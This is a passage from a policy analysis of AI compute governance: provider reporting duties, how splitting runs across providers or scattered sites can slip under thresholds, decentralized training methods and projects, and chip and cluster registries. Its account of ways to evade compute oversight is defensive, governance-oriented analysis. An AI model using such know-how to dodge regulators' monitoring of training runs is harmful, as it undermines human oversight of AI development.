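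No single provider of that size would see much, because no customer could reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one such company in any practical time. Egan and Heim would apply the duties only to services with enough chips to exceed the threshold, which would exempt all 20,000 providers. That would keep costs down, but those providers could together supply a very large run.

When computing power is resold, the company that owns the chips may know only the reseller, who may know only another reseller. Under the 2024 proposal, American providers would have to make foreign resellers run their own identity checks and pass on reports of large training runs. They would have to drop a reseller within 30 days if they knew it had not fixed problems. These checks would be only as reliable as the least reliable reseller in the chain, and a report could take 30 days to reach the department.

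Online marketplaces, where owners of spare chips rent them to strangers, could shorten the chain. A marketplace handles the orders and often the payments, so it can see that one customer is renting from fifty owners when each owner sees only a small order. That makes it the obvious place to check who the customer is. But the 2024 proposal defines a reseller by the account it holds with a provider, and a platform that only introduces the two sides may not hold one. A law would have to name such platforms explicitly.

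Compliance costs take a much larger share of revenue at a small company. A provider that rents out 290 H100s constantly at $2 an hour each earns about $5.1 million a year. If the rules required one employee and some software, at an assumed $200,000 a year, compliance would take 4% of its revenue. The same expense would take 39% for a provider with 29 chips and 0.04% for one with 29,000. Many small providers would close or sell to a larger company. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rules could concentrate power further in the biggest clouds, which would defeat the purpose of spreading compute.

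Most of that expense comes from having a compliance program at all, because a provider may have very few customers to check. Even if the threshold were only 10^24 FLOP a year, a provider with 290 H100s could serve at most three customers above it. Checking three companies that each spend over a million dollars is manageable, but writing procedures, certifying them every year and preparing for inspections costs nearly the same whether the provider has three such customers or none.

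A government could take over much of this fixed cost by providing standard forms and free software. The 2024 proposal would lower this cost by letting a company that only resells a larger provider's service adopt that provider's program, and by having an industry consortium give smaller companies tools and expertise. But verifying every foreign customer, as the proposal requires, would be expensive for a small provider with many small accounts. Heim and colleagues report criticism that the requirement would harm privacy and competitiveness without doing much against cyberattacks.

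### Owners who train on their own chips

A university that trains a model on its own 290 chips has no provider to bill it, check its identity or refuse it service. The university has to fill all four roles itself, including the duty to stop its own run. The same is true of Google, but a regulator can inspect Google much more easily than thousands of small sites.

The loss is greatest for enforcement, which is why Egan and Heim favor cloud access over chip exports. A regulator that wants an independent check on an owner has to rely on someone else who deals with that owner. The chip seller could verify the buyer once, as a gun dealer does, but would not know what happened afterwards. A company that houses other people's machines knows how much power they draw and could disconnect them. An owner that keeps its chips in its own building would be visible only through a hardware register.

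Rules could require owners to keep the same records as a provider. A university cluster already has software that schedules jobs and logs their length, so a yearly report of its largest jobs might take a few days of staff time. The report would help an honest university notice that one of its researchers was running something worrying. It would do little to expose an owner who wanted to hide a run, because that owner would write the report.

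Volunteers who lend their chips to a joint project fall somewhere between owners and providers. The 2024 proposal covers free services, but it defines an account as a formal business relationship, which someone lending a home computer to strangers hardly has. The know-your-customer duty fits the project's organizer much better, since treating every volunteer as a cloud company would be absurd. If a contributor rents the chips it lends, the provider can still check that contributor, though the provider may see only an order for eight chips.

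### Splitting a run among providers

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by splitting their money into smaller deposits at different banks or on different days. This is called structuring, and it is now a crime even if the money was legally obtained. In compute structuring, a developer similarly divides a training computation so that each part stays below the threshold at which a provider would report it.

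Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would make it difficult to split a run across providers to stay below the threshold at each one. They expect each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers, and few are large enough. The argument was stronger in 2024, because it assumes that there are few large providers and that a dangerous run needs far more compute than the threshold. Both assumptions fail if chips spread and better methods bring the compute for a dangerous run down toward the threshold.

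Providers must compare records to detect a customer who splits compute purchases among them. The hypothetical ledger below shows what three customers bought from ten providers over the same 100 days, in units of 10^24 FLOP. Each provider has to report any customer who uses more than 10 units (10^25 FLOP) of its compute.

| Provider | Customer A | Customer B | Customer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
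| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **70** | **12** | **14** |

If the providers report separately, the authority hears only about Customer C. Adding up the columns shows that Customer A bought five times as much compute as C, although no provider sold it more than 9×10^24 FLOP. Customer A's total of 7×10^25 FLOP is as much as 20,000 H100s can do in 100 days.

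The total is only an upper limit on the size of any one run. Customer A may have trained seven unrelated models, or it may have bought from ten companies because none had enough chips to spare. Customer B is also over the threshold, but it might run a translation service and never have trained a large model. The authority would have to ask both what they were doing. Providers could help by checking how much data moved in and out of their clusters, since chips at different companies must communicate to train one model.

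A shared ledger needs more data than separate reports do. Nine of the ten providers had no customer above 10^25 FLOP, so they would have had nothing to contribute under the original rule. To find Customer A, the providers would all have to submit records of smaller customers, perhaps everyone above 10^24 FLOP, and recognize A as the same customer across providers. That is difficult if A buys through several companies with hidden owners. Heim and colleagues add that providers should record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total compute, because a customer with enough chips for a large run may stay with one provider only briefly.

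### Objections to pooling and the experience of banks

American antitrust law may forbid competing companies from sharing lists of customers and sales, because they could use the lists to divide the market or keep prices high. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what it would allow. They cite as precedent a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that companies could share information about cyber threats if they designed the exchange properly. A list of who is buying how much computing power is more commercially sensitive than a description of a virus, so the precedent may not cover it.

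Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names that appear on all their lists without revealing the others. They would still need a way to add up what each shared customer had bought. A simpler solution is to send the records to a government office that keeps each provider's records from its rivals. This removes most of the competition problem but gives the government a list of everyone who does serious AI work, the kind of list that advocates of dispersal fear a ruler would misuse.

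Heim and colleagues play down the privacy problem because only a few large corporations would be involved, and European privacy law mainly protects individuals. That is less reassuring when there are many small users, because a lower reporting threshold would cover research groups and perhaps individual researchers. Foreign customers also worry about surveillance by the United States, which in 2022 used its surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. If American providers had to pool records of foreign customers, some of those customers would move to providers in countries with no such rule, and their training runs would no longer appear in the pooled records.

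Bank reporting shows how much such a system can cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. The company sells compliance products, so its estimate may be high. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the government office that collects banks' reports, had a budget of $229 million for 2024. On these figures, financial institutions spend more than 150 times FinCEN's budget.

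Banks largely ignored the reporting rules from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid them. A bank that can be fined for missing a report but not for filing a needless one will report anything doubtful, and compute providers would have the same incentive.

Automatic screening would add many false alarms. Suppose providers had software with 95% accuracy and applied it to 10,000 large workloads, ten of which were undeclared training runs. It would flag about 500 harmless workloads along with nine or ten of the training runs, so about 98% of the alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues also think a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and following up when the software is unsure. Large training runs last for weeks,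 so a provider would have time to call the customer before filing a report.

Compute providers would have far fewer customers to check than banks do. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 2.5×10^29 FLOP in a year, enough for at most 250,000 customers to use 10^24 FLOP each. The real number would be much smaller because a few developers use so much of the total. Compliance is therefore unlikely to cost as much as it does in banking unless the rules cover every small account, as the 2024 proposal would for foreigners.

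But the reporting threshold would have to fall as training methods improved, and lowering it is politically difficult. FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old plan to collect information on much smaller international payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. A compute regulator might have to win a similar argument every few years.

Even a ledger that everyone accepted would total purchases only by customer. It could reveal one developer who uses ten providers, but not a thousand small labs that each rent 29 chips for a joint project. Each lab would be a real, separate customer, well below even the lower reporting threshold. The authority could combine their rentals only if the labs had to name the project when they rented the chips.

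## Training one large model on scattered hardware

A thousand small labs renting 29 chips each matter to an overseer only if all those chips can train one model together. Until recently this was impractical, because chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training. Newer methods need much less exchange, and several projects have used them to train models over ordinary internet connections. The largest run these projects are known to have finished used about 1/200 of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law.

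### Why training needs fast connections

The simplest way to split a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own part of the data. After every batch, each group calculates how it would adjust the parameters. The groups average these adjustments, or gradients, and all make the same change before starting the next batch. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so each group must send and receive a message as long as the model, often hundreds of thousands of times during a run.

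Epoch AI calculated what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, if the groups had home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second. With 32 bits per number, one exchange would take about eight days:

2 × 671×10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60×10^6 bits per second) ≈ 720,000 seconds

The factor of two covers sending and receiving. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which works out to about 235,000 exchanges. At eight days per exchange, training would take more than 5,000 years. For each exchange to finish within ten minutes on the same connection, the model could have at most 600 million parameters.

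Connections in a data center are thousands of times faster than those between scattered machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers tens of gigabytes per second. Distance also adds delay. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that every extra connection along the way adds time, and that even the speed of light becomes a limit over long distances.

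Ordinary training also requires every chip to finish a step before any can begin the next, so one broken chip stops them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta could replace the faulty part and resume from a saved copy, but in a volunteer network someone may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would hardly advance. Erdil concluded that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

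### Linking a company's own sites

A rich company can solve the problem by building faster connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an example with 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The data centers would together draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. In 100 days they could perform 5×10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4.

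The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would exchange gradients about every five seconds. Epoch AI wanted each exchange to take no more than a quarter of a second, so that the run would last at most 5% longer than at a single site. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometers of fiber between the sites, so the amount of data is a bigger problem than the distance. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The whole network would still cost only about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

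Companies have already done this on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its sites.

None of this would hide a very large run. Epoch AI's satellite surveys may miss data centers that draw less than 100 megawatts, but the smallest site in its example draws 300. A single operator would also run all 23 sites and would need permits to build in many states. A company could divide a run of 10^26 FLOP among sites too small to find by satellite, but its own records would still show the whole run, as with the twenty data centers described earlier.

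Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to link distant sites only when they can't get enough electricity in one place. A single campus is more reliable and can use any training method, including ones that need constant communication.

### Exchanging less data

Groups that can't afford their own fiber have to send less. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. All groups start with the same copy of the model. Each then trains its copy alone for a number of steps, perhaps 100, without contacting the others. Afterwards it subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference. The groups average the differences, apply the result to the shared model and start another round:

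new parameters = old parameters − α × (average difference)

α sets how far the shared model moves. Suppose two groups start a round with a parameter at 0.50. One ends the round with 0.44 and the other with 0.48, so the differences are 0.06 and 0.02 and the average is 0.04. If α is 1, both groups start the next round with 0.46.

Douillard and colleagues found that groups could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. That cuts communication by a factor of 500.

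Later methods also shorten each message. A group can round its numbers from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or send only the largest changes. It keeps a record of what it left out and adds this to its next message. In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues had each group send only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, rounded to two bits, which made the messages 146 times shorter. The groups also trained alone for 30 steps at a time, so each sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. The same reduction would shorten the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to a little over one year, although in Covenant's system each group also has to download the other groups' messages.

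A further version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while the chips keep working. Combined with infrequent exchanges and 4-bit numbers, this cuts the bandwidth needed to about a hundredth of what ordinary data parallelism requires.

### What it costs

While the groups train alone, their copies of the model drift apart. The average of several different copies is usually worse than one copy that learned from all the data together, and the loss grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with n groups would need this many times the compute of a run at one site:

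M(n) = 1.5^(log₈ n)

| Groups | Compute needed, compared with one site |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times (from experiments) |
| 50 | 2.1 times |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

Everything after the first row is extrapolation, and the last row is Epoch AI's rough estimate. If that estimate is right, the fifty institutions with 580 H100s each could perform 10^26 FLOP together in 100 days, but their model would be only about as good as one trained with 4.7×10^25 FLOP at a single site. With a thousand small labs, the equivalent would be 2.6×10^25 FLOP. Compute thresholds count every operation equally, so they somewhat overstate the danger of a scattered run.

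Chips also sit idle while they wait for messages, which adds to the cost but doesn't affect what the model learns from each operation. Covenant's groups trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of the time training. In INTELLECT-1, the groups trained for about 38 minutes and then communicated for about eight, so they spent 82% of the time training.

DiLoCo also limits who can take part, because every group has to hold the complete model, and training needs several times as much memory as the parameters alone. This is why Covenant asked each contributor for at least eight Nvidia B200s. A university department might have such a server, but a household with one graphics card could not take part.

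Smaller contributors can join if the project splits the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds a few of the model's layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the intermediate results to whoever holds the next layers. According to *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up only about 2 gigabytes, which is small enough for an ordinary graphics card. But participants have to pass on results constantly, not once every 20 minutes. Long's company, Pluralis Research, found a way to make these transfers about 100 times smaller.

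Participants spend a smaller share of their time communicating when the model is larger, because doubling the width of its layers doubles the length of the messages they send each other but quadruples the calculation each must do. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues considered it an open question whether pipeline parallelism could save as much communication as DiLoCo. Pluralis has since used pipeline parallelism in a public run.

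### What the open projects have trained

The table lists the main runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. Compute is calculated as 6ND, as earlier. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues produced the three scores by testing all the models in the same way.

| Model | Parameters and tokens | Training compute | Contributors | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
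| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6×10^22 FLOP | Approved, up to 14 at a time | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 FLOP | Approved | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | Open, about 17 at a time | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion, 0.5 trillion | 2.6×10^22 FLOP | Open, 330 nodes in total | not in the comparison |

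INTELLECT-1 used basic DiLoCo, exchanging 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller Alibaba model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute.

The startup Nous Research trained Consilience with a method called DeMo, which communicates after every step but sends the most important changes first. The model used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on the exam. Its training data also differed, so the result doesn't prove that the method failed, but it makes compute a poor guide to what these projects have achieved.

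Covenant-72B did much better. It slightly outscored Meta's Llama 2 70B on the exam, 67.1% to 65.6%, though it did worse on some tests of common sense. A fairer comparison is LLM360's K2, which took about 5.5×10^23 FLOP in an ordinary data center and scored 65.5%. The experiments with eight groups suggest that scattering the chips wasted a third or more of Covenant's compute. If so, it should have scored lower than K2. But Covenant's newer training data may have hidden the loss, and Lidin and colleagues admit that the comparison is not controlled. Llama 2 70B and K2 are also both old models.

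Pluralis-8B is a small model, but it comes closest to the idea of a million households. Its 330 contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards connected over the internet. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout. The network processed 63% as much text as data-center H100s with the same nominal computing power would have. Avraham and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, also trained a version of the model in the ordinary way, and the two versions predicted text almost equally well.

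Together, the machines did only as much work as about 19 H100s would at the speed assumed earlier. To complete 10^26 FLOP in 40 days, the network would have needed almost 4,000 times as much computing power. The run also had some central control, so an authority would have known to contact Pluralis. One program, which Pluralis calls the Authorizer, admitted every participant and assigned each one to a part of the model, and Pluralis hosted the services that monitored the run and saved copies.

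Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, by contrast, began with QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba, and improved it through reinforcement learning, with more than 800 nodes generating answers. Such work is much easier to scatter because a machine that generates answers needs a copy of the model and occasional updates, can use a version that is a few steps old, and sends back only text. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, although this may reflect common problems with reinforcement learning rather than the scattered hardware.

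Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest finished run as of late 2026. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published in June, lists it as the largest known, and Pluralis-8B took only about a twentieth as much compute. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a trillion-parameter model, made by the part of the Bittensor network that had trained Covenant-72B. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would take 1.2×10^26 FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B. There is no sign yet of a finished model.

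### How large the networks could become

Epoch AI published the most detailed forecast in December 2025. At the time, the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as Grok 4. But their compute had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for the leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close after about five and a half years, in 2031.

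Epoch AI concludes that internet speed is unlikely to be the main limit on this kind of training soon. It estimates that INTELLECT-1 could have trained a model eight times as large over the same connections if it had used 4-bit numbers and sent only a quarter of them. A model that size should also learn from eight times as much data, so this would allow 64 times the compute. Sending data while the chips worked could allow another fourfold increase. Nobody has tested all these methods together at that scale.

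Gathering enough chips is the harder problem. One precedent Epoch AI considers is the volunteer project Folding@home, which reached 2.43×10^18 operations per second at its peak. If volunteers' machines could train at full speed for 100 days, a network that fast could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-4. At 30% of full speed, which Epoch AI assumes for large data centers, the total would be about 6×10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold.

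The other precedent is Bitcoin, which pays users to run the machines that secure the currency. Epoch AI values those machines and their buildings at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could train a model using 3×10^27 FLOP.

Long finds Bitcoin much more encouraging because he compares electricity use. Bitcoin machines drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. He argues that a network that pays its members can therefore assemble far more computing power than any company. But Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, and AI chips cost much more per watt. At Epoch AI's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, 17 gigawatts of AI computing would cost about $500 billion.

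Epoch AI estimates from these precedents that the networks of late 2025 could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Because runs could also last longer, training compute could increase 50- to 5,000-fold, and Epoch AI expects rapid growth to last another three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, training compute would grow 50-fold in only 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. So either growth slows or the networks reach these limits by late 2028. By then the leading companies' runs, if they kept growing fivefold a year, would use about 5×10^28 FLOP, about 16 times what a network with Bitcoin's resources could supply.

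Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that decentralized projects are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade. Scattered training also reduces quality, which would put them further behind. Epoch AI still expects that, as chips and methods improve, these projects will produce useful open models that don't trail the leaders by much.

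Later events fit the cautious part of this forecast. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which appeared about 15 months earlier. Compute therefore grew about fivefold a year, no faster than at the leading companies. Covenant had room for 20 contributors at a time but averaged 17, and the team had to extend its training schedule because so few took part. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in an ordinary data center.

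Funding is also limited. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading startups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. At $2 an hour for an H100, one training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost almost all of that, even with all the hardware at a single site.

### Why analysts disagree about urgency

Researchers who largely agree about the technology disagree about how soon governments need to act. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the fears were overstated. Kryś and colleagues think customer checks and methods for recognizing training runs are developing too slowly.

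Part of the disagreement is about what to compare decentralized runs with. Heim and Pilz were discussing leading models, and Epoch AI's forecast also measures the distance to the frontier. Compute thresholds, unlike the frontier, stay fixed until someone changes them. The next table shows when decentralized runs would reach two of these thresholds, starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026.

| Threshold | Multiple of Covenant-72B's compute | At 20-fold growth a year | At fivefold growth a year |
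|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 21 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 210 | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |

On either trend, decentralized runs would pass both thresholds before 2030, even if they never caught up with the leading companies. Reaching the higher threshold in 100 days would take a network larger than Folding@home. Runs that pass the thresholds but trail the leaders are more worrying if a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, stays dangerous after the leaders have moved on than if only the most advanced models are dangerous. Better methods also keep lowering the compute such an ability needs.

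The compute gap with the frontier may also be smaller than it looked in 2025. The Claude models that advanced the state of the art with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The gap in ability is still wide, at two or three years by Clark's comparison. The leading companies have better data, better methods and far more reinforcement learning. A volunteer network would not automatically gain these advantages even if it obtained 200 times as many chips.

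Another disagreement is about who would attempt a scattered run. Epoch AI's forecast concerns open projects that have to attract volunteers or investors, but a wealthy developer trying to avoid regulation wouldn't need to recruit anyone. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models this case and finds that small dispersed sites could together exceed the existing thresholds, though at a higher cost than one large data center. The main uncertainty is that its estimates of lost efficiency come from experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion parameters, far below the scale it models. The developer would also need a reason to pay more, and today's rules hardly provide one, since most of them require disclosure and precautions rather than forbidding the run. A strict limit on training would provide a much stronger reason, so tracking chips, which Rahman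 recommends among other measures, becomes more important as the rules get stricter.

Reinforcement learning could make all these estimates too reassuring. Epoch AI's precedents and the 5,000-year calculation concern training from scratch, which needs the most communication. A group could instead download a model on which a large company had already spent 10^25 FLOP and do only the later training itself. It would then need neither fast connections nor most of the compute. INTELLECT-2 showed that strangers can organize such work, but not that the work produces a better model. Erdil, who was very doubtful about training leading models over the internet, was much less sure about reinforcement learning and said researchers did not yet understand it well.

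The open projects, at least, are easy to track. Pluralis ran a public dashboard, Covenant used a public blockchain, and both published technical reports. If decentralized runs began to grow 20-fold a year again, governments would probably notice, but they would have only about a year before such runs passed the EU's threshold. That is too little time to find chips already sold to thousands of owners with no record of the sales.

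## Registering and locating chips held by many owners

A government with a record of who holds the chips, and where, can look for a large run even if no developer reports it and no cloud company sees the whole of it. Nobody has a complete record today. Epoch AI estimates the world total from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and press coverage, as described in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A government could register clusters, individual chips or both, and check the entries by inspection or by signals from the chips. Spreading the chips over many owners and sites creates more entries and makes each one harder to check from outside.

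### Two reporting lines for clusters

Executive Order 14110 set the first American reporting threshold for computing clusters. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, it covered single data centers with 100-gigabit-per-second networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach that maximum at their 16-bit speed. The requirement ended with the order in January 2025.

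This threshold was high enough that a cluster just below it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month at the speed assumed earlier. A company could also have owned several such clusters in different places without reporting any of them. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same numbers but did not require the chips to be in a single data center.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lower threshold. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Countries would have to declare every cluster that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in speed or 1,280 gigabytes in memory (as much as 16 H100s have). Chips would count as one cluster if they are housed together,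 if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work jointly over any network.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 partly because that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed it by accident. A cluster of that size is also slow. They calculate that it would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the lower chip speed assumed in earlier sections, those times would be 18 days and five years.

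A cluster of 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, yet it would have fallen below the order's threshold even if all the chips were in one building. Under the draft treaty, that building would have to register. If the chips were divided among fifty institutions with 580 each, or a thousand labs with 29 each, every institution or lab would also have to register, but a household with one H100 would not. If a million households trained a model together, their chips would legally be one cluster, but someone would first have to notice that they were working together.

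The draft lets owners keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, under monitoring, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move into bigger monitored buildings and their owners would use them remotely. The chips would still belong to many owners but would be kept in fewer places, and whoever ran a building could disconnect an owner.

Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Rahman. Scher and colleagues designed their threshold for a world that has agreed to stop developing more capable AI. A government that only wanted to know about dangerous runs could set its threshold anywhere between 16 and 100,000.

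### Finding clusters from outside

Some owners will not register, so the authority needs another way to find them. Satellites can detect the heat from a large site and the heavy transmission lines that supply it, as well as the cooling equipment and substations described earlier.

These signs disappear as sites get smaller. At 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 10,000 chips draw 8.5 megawatts and 1,000 draw 0.85 megawatts. Sixteen chips draw about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as eleven households, and fit in an ordinary room. The next table gives Scher and colleagues' ratings of the methods a government could use inside its own borders.

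| H100-equivalents at a site | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Sales records | Inspections | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Very useful | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Somewhat | No | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | No | No | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
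| 16 | No | No | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. That may be optimistic, because Epoch AI's satellite survey may miss sites almost twelve times that size. But intelligence agencies have better satellites and can spy in other ways.

Power use is also an ambiguous sign of AI training. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminum smelters, which use about as much electricity as large data centers, to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data center. Even in a known data center, inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study has measured how often monitoring power use raises false alarms. It also reports that training BLOOM, a large open language model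 from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of only 150 kilowatts, about as much as 120 households use.

### How many entries a register would have

The number of registry entries depends on how the chips are grouped. The table divides 15.7 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate from December 2025, into sites of equal size. That total is close to the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were in operation at the end of 2025, after allowing for a delay between sale and use. The assumed update interval is 90 days, as the draft treaty requires.

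| H100-equivalents per site | Sites | Power at each site | Updates per year | Typical owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 52 | 255 MW | about 210 | Very large company |
| 1,000 | 15,700 | 0.85 MW | 63,000 | Cloud firm, university or public laboratory |
| 16 | 980,000 | 14 kW | 3.9 million | Small firm, research group or wealthy individual |

With 52 sites, an authority could keep inspectors at each one permanently. The United States already stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and doing the same at 52 sites would take 104 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so 15,700 sites would be about 22 times as many. If a two-person team could visit 100 sites a year, annual visits would take 314 inspectors for 15,700 sites and almost 20,000 for 980,000 sites.

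Random inspections would need far fewer people. Suppose someone uses 29,000 registered chips for a secret run while inspectors make 1,000 random visits. The inspectors have about an 85% chance of visiting at least one participating site, whether the chips are spread across 29 sites with 1,000 chips each or about 1,800 sites with 16 each. The chance is about the same because each small site is less likely to be visited, but more sites are taking part.

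Even after inspectors find a small site, Rahman warns, a regulator may not be able to prove that it belongs to a larger run. But evidence from one site could expose all the others, so he recommends coordinated visits across a suspected network.

The consequences of a missing entry depend on the size of the site. An authority that overlooked one site of 300,000 chips would miss enough chips to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days, but a site that size is almost impossible to overlook. If the register missed 1% of the smaller sites, it would miss 157,000 chips, enough for five such runs in 100 days. However, if each owner had 16 chips, about 1,800 owners would have to find each other and cooperate to complete a single run in that time.

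Lowering the registration threshold would reduce privacy. A list of 52 sites would contain little that satellite surveys and news reports haven't already revealed, but a list of 980,000 would include small businesses and perhaps some home addresses, and burglars could use it to find half a million dollars' worth of chips.

As algorithms improve, smaller clusters need monitoring. At the slow rate of threefold a year, the minimum size to monitor would fall from 100,000 H100s to 16 in eight years. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, the same drop would take about two years. Starting from 16, the minimum would fall below a single H100 within three years at the slow rate. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their treaty also restricts research on better training methods.

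Real sites vary enormously in size, so the early work is easier than the table suggests. Scher and colleagues would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest in the second year. This order would register most of the chips long before most of the clusters. A society that deliberately spread its chips would lose much of this advantage.

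### From the factory to the scrapyard

A chip registry tracks individual chips instead of listing sites. In Scher and colleagues' version, monitoring starts while factories are making the processor and its memory, and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. The registry records each chip's serial number and location. Owners must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving or selling chips. Broken chips count as working until an official certifies their destruction, because somebody might repair them.

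The registry would show that a particular chip left the factory and that somebody accepted responsibility for it, but not what the chip was computing. Spreading ownership would hardly affect the first stages of tracking, since most AI chips come from two or three plants, although China is building its own supply chain. Counting the chips is still a lot of work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, which was expensive and open to abuse.

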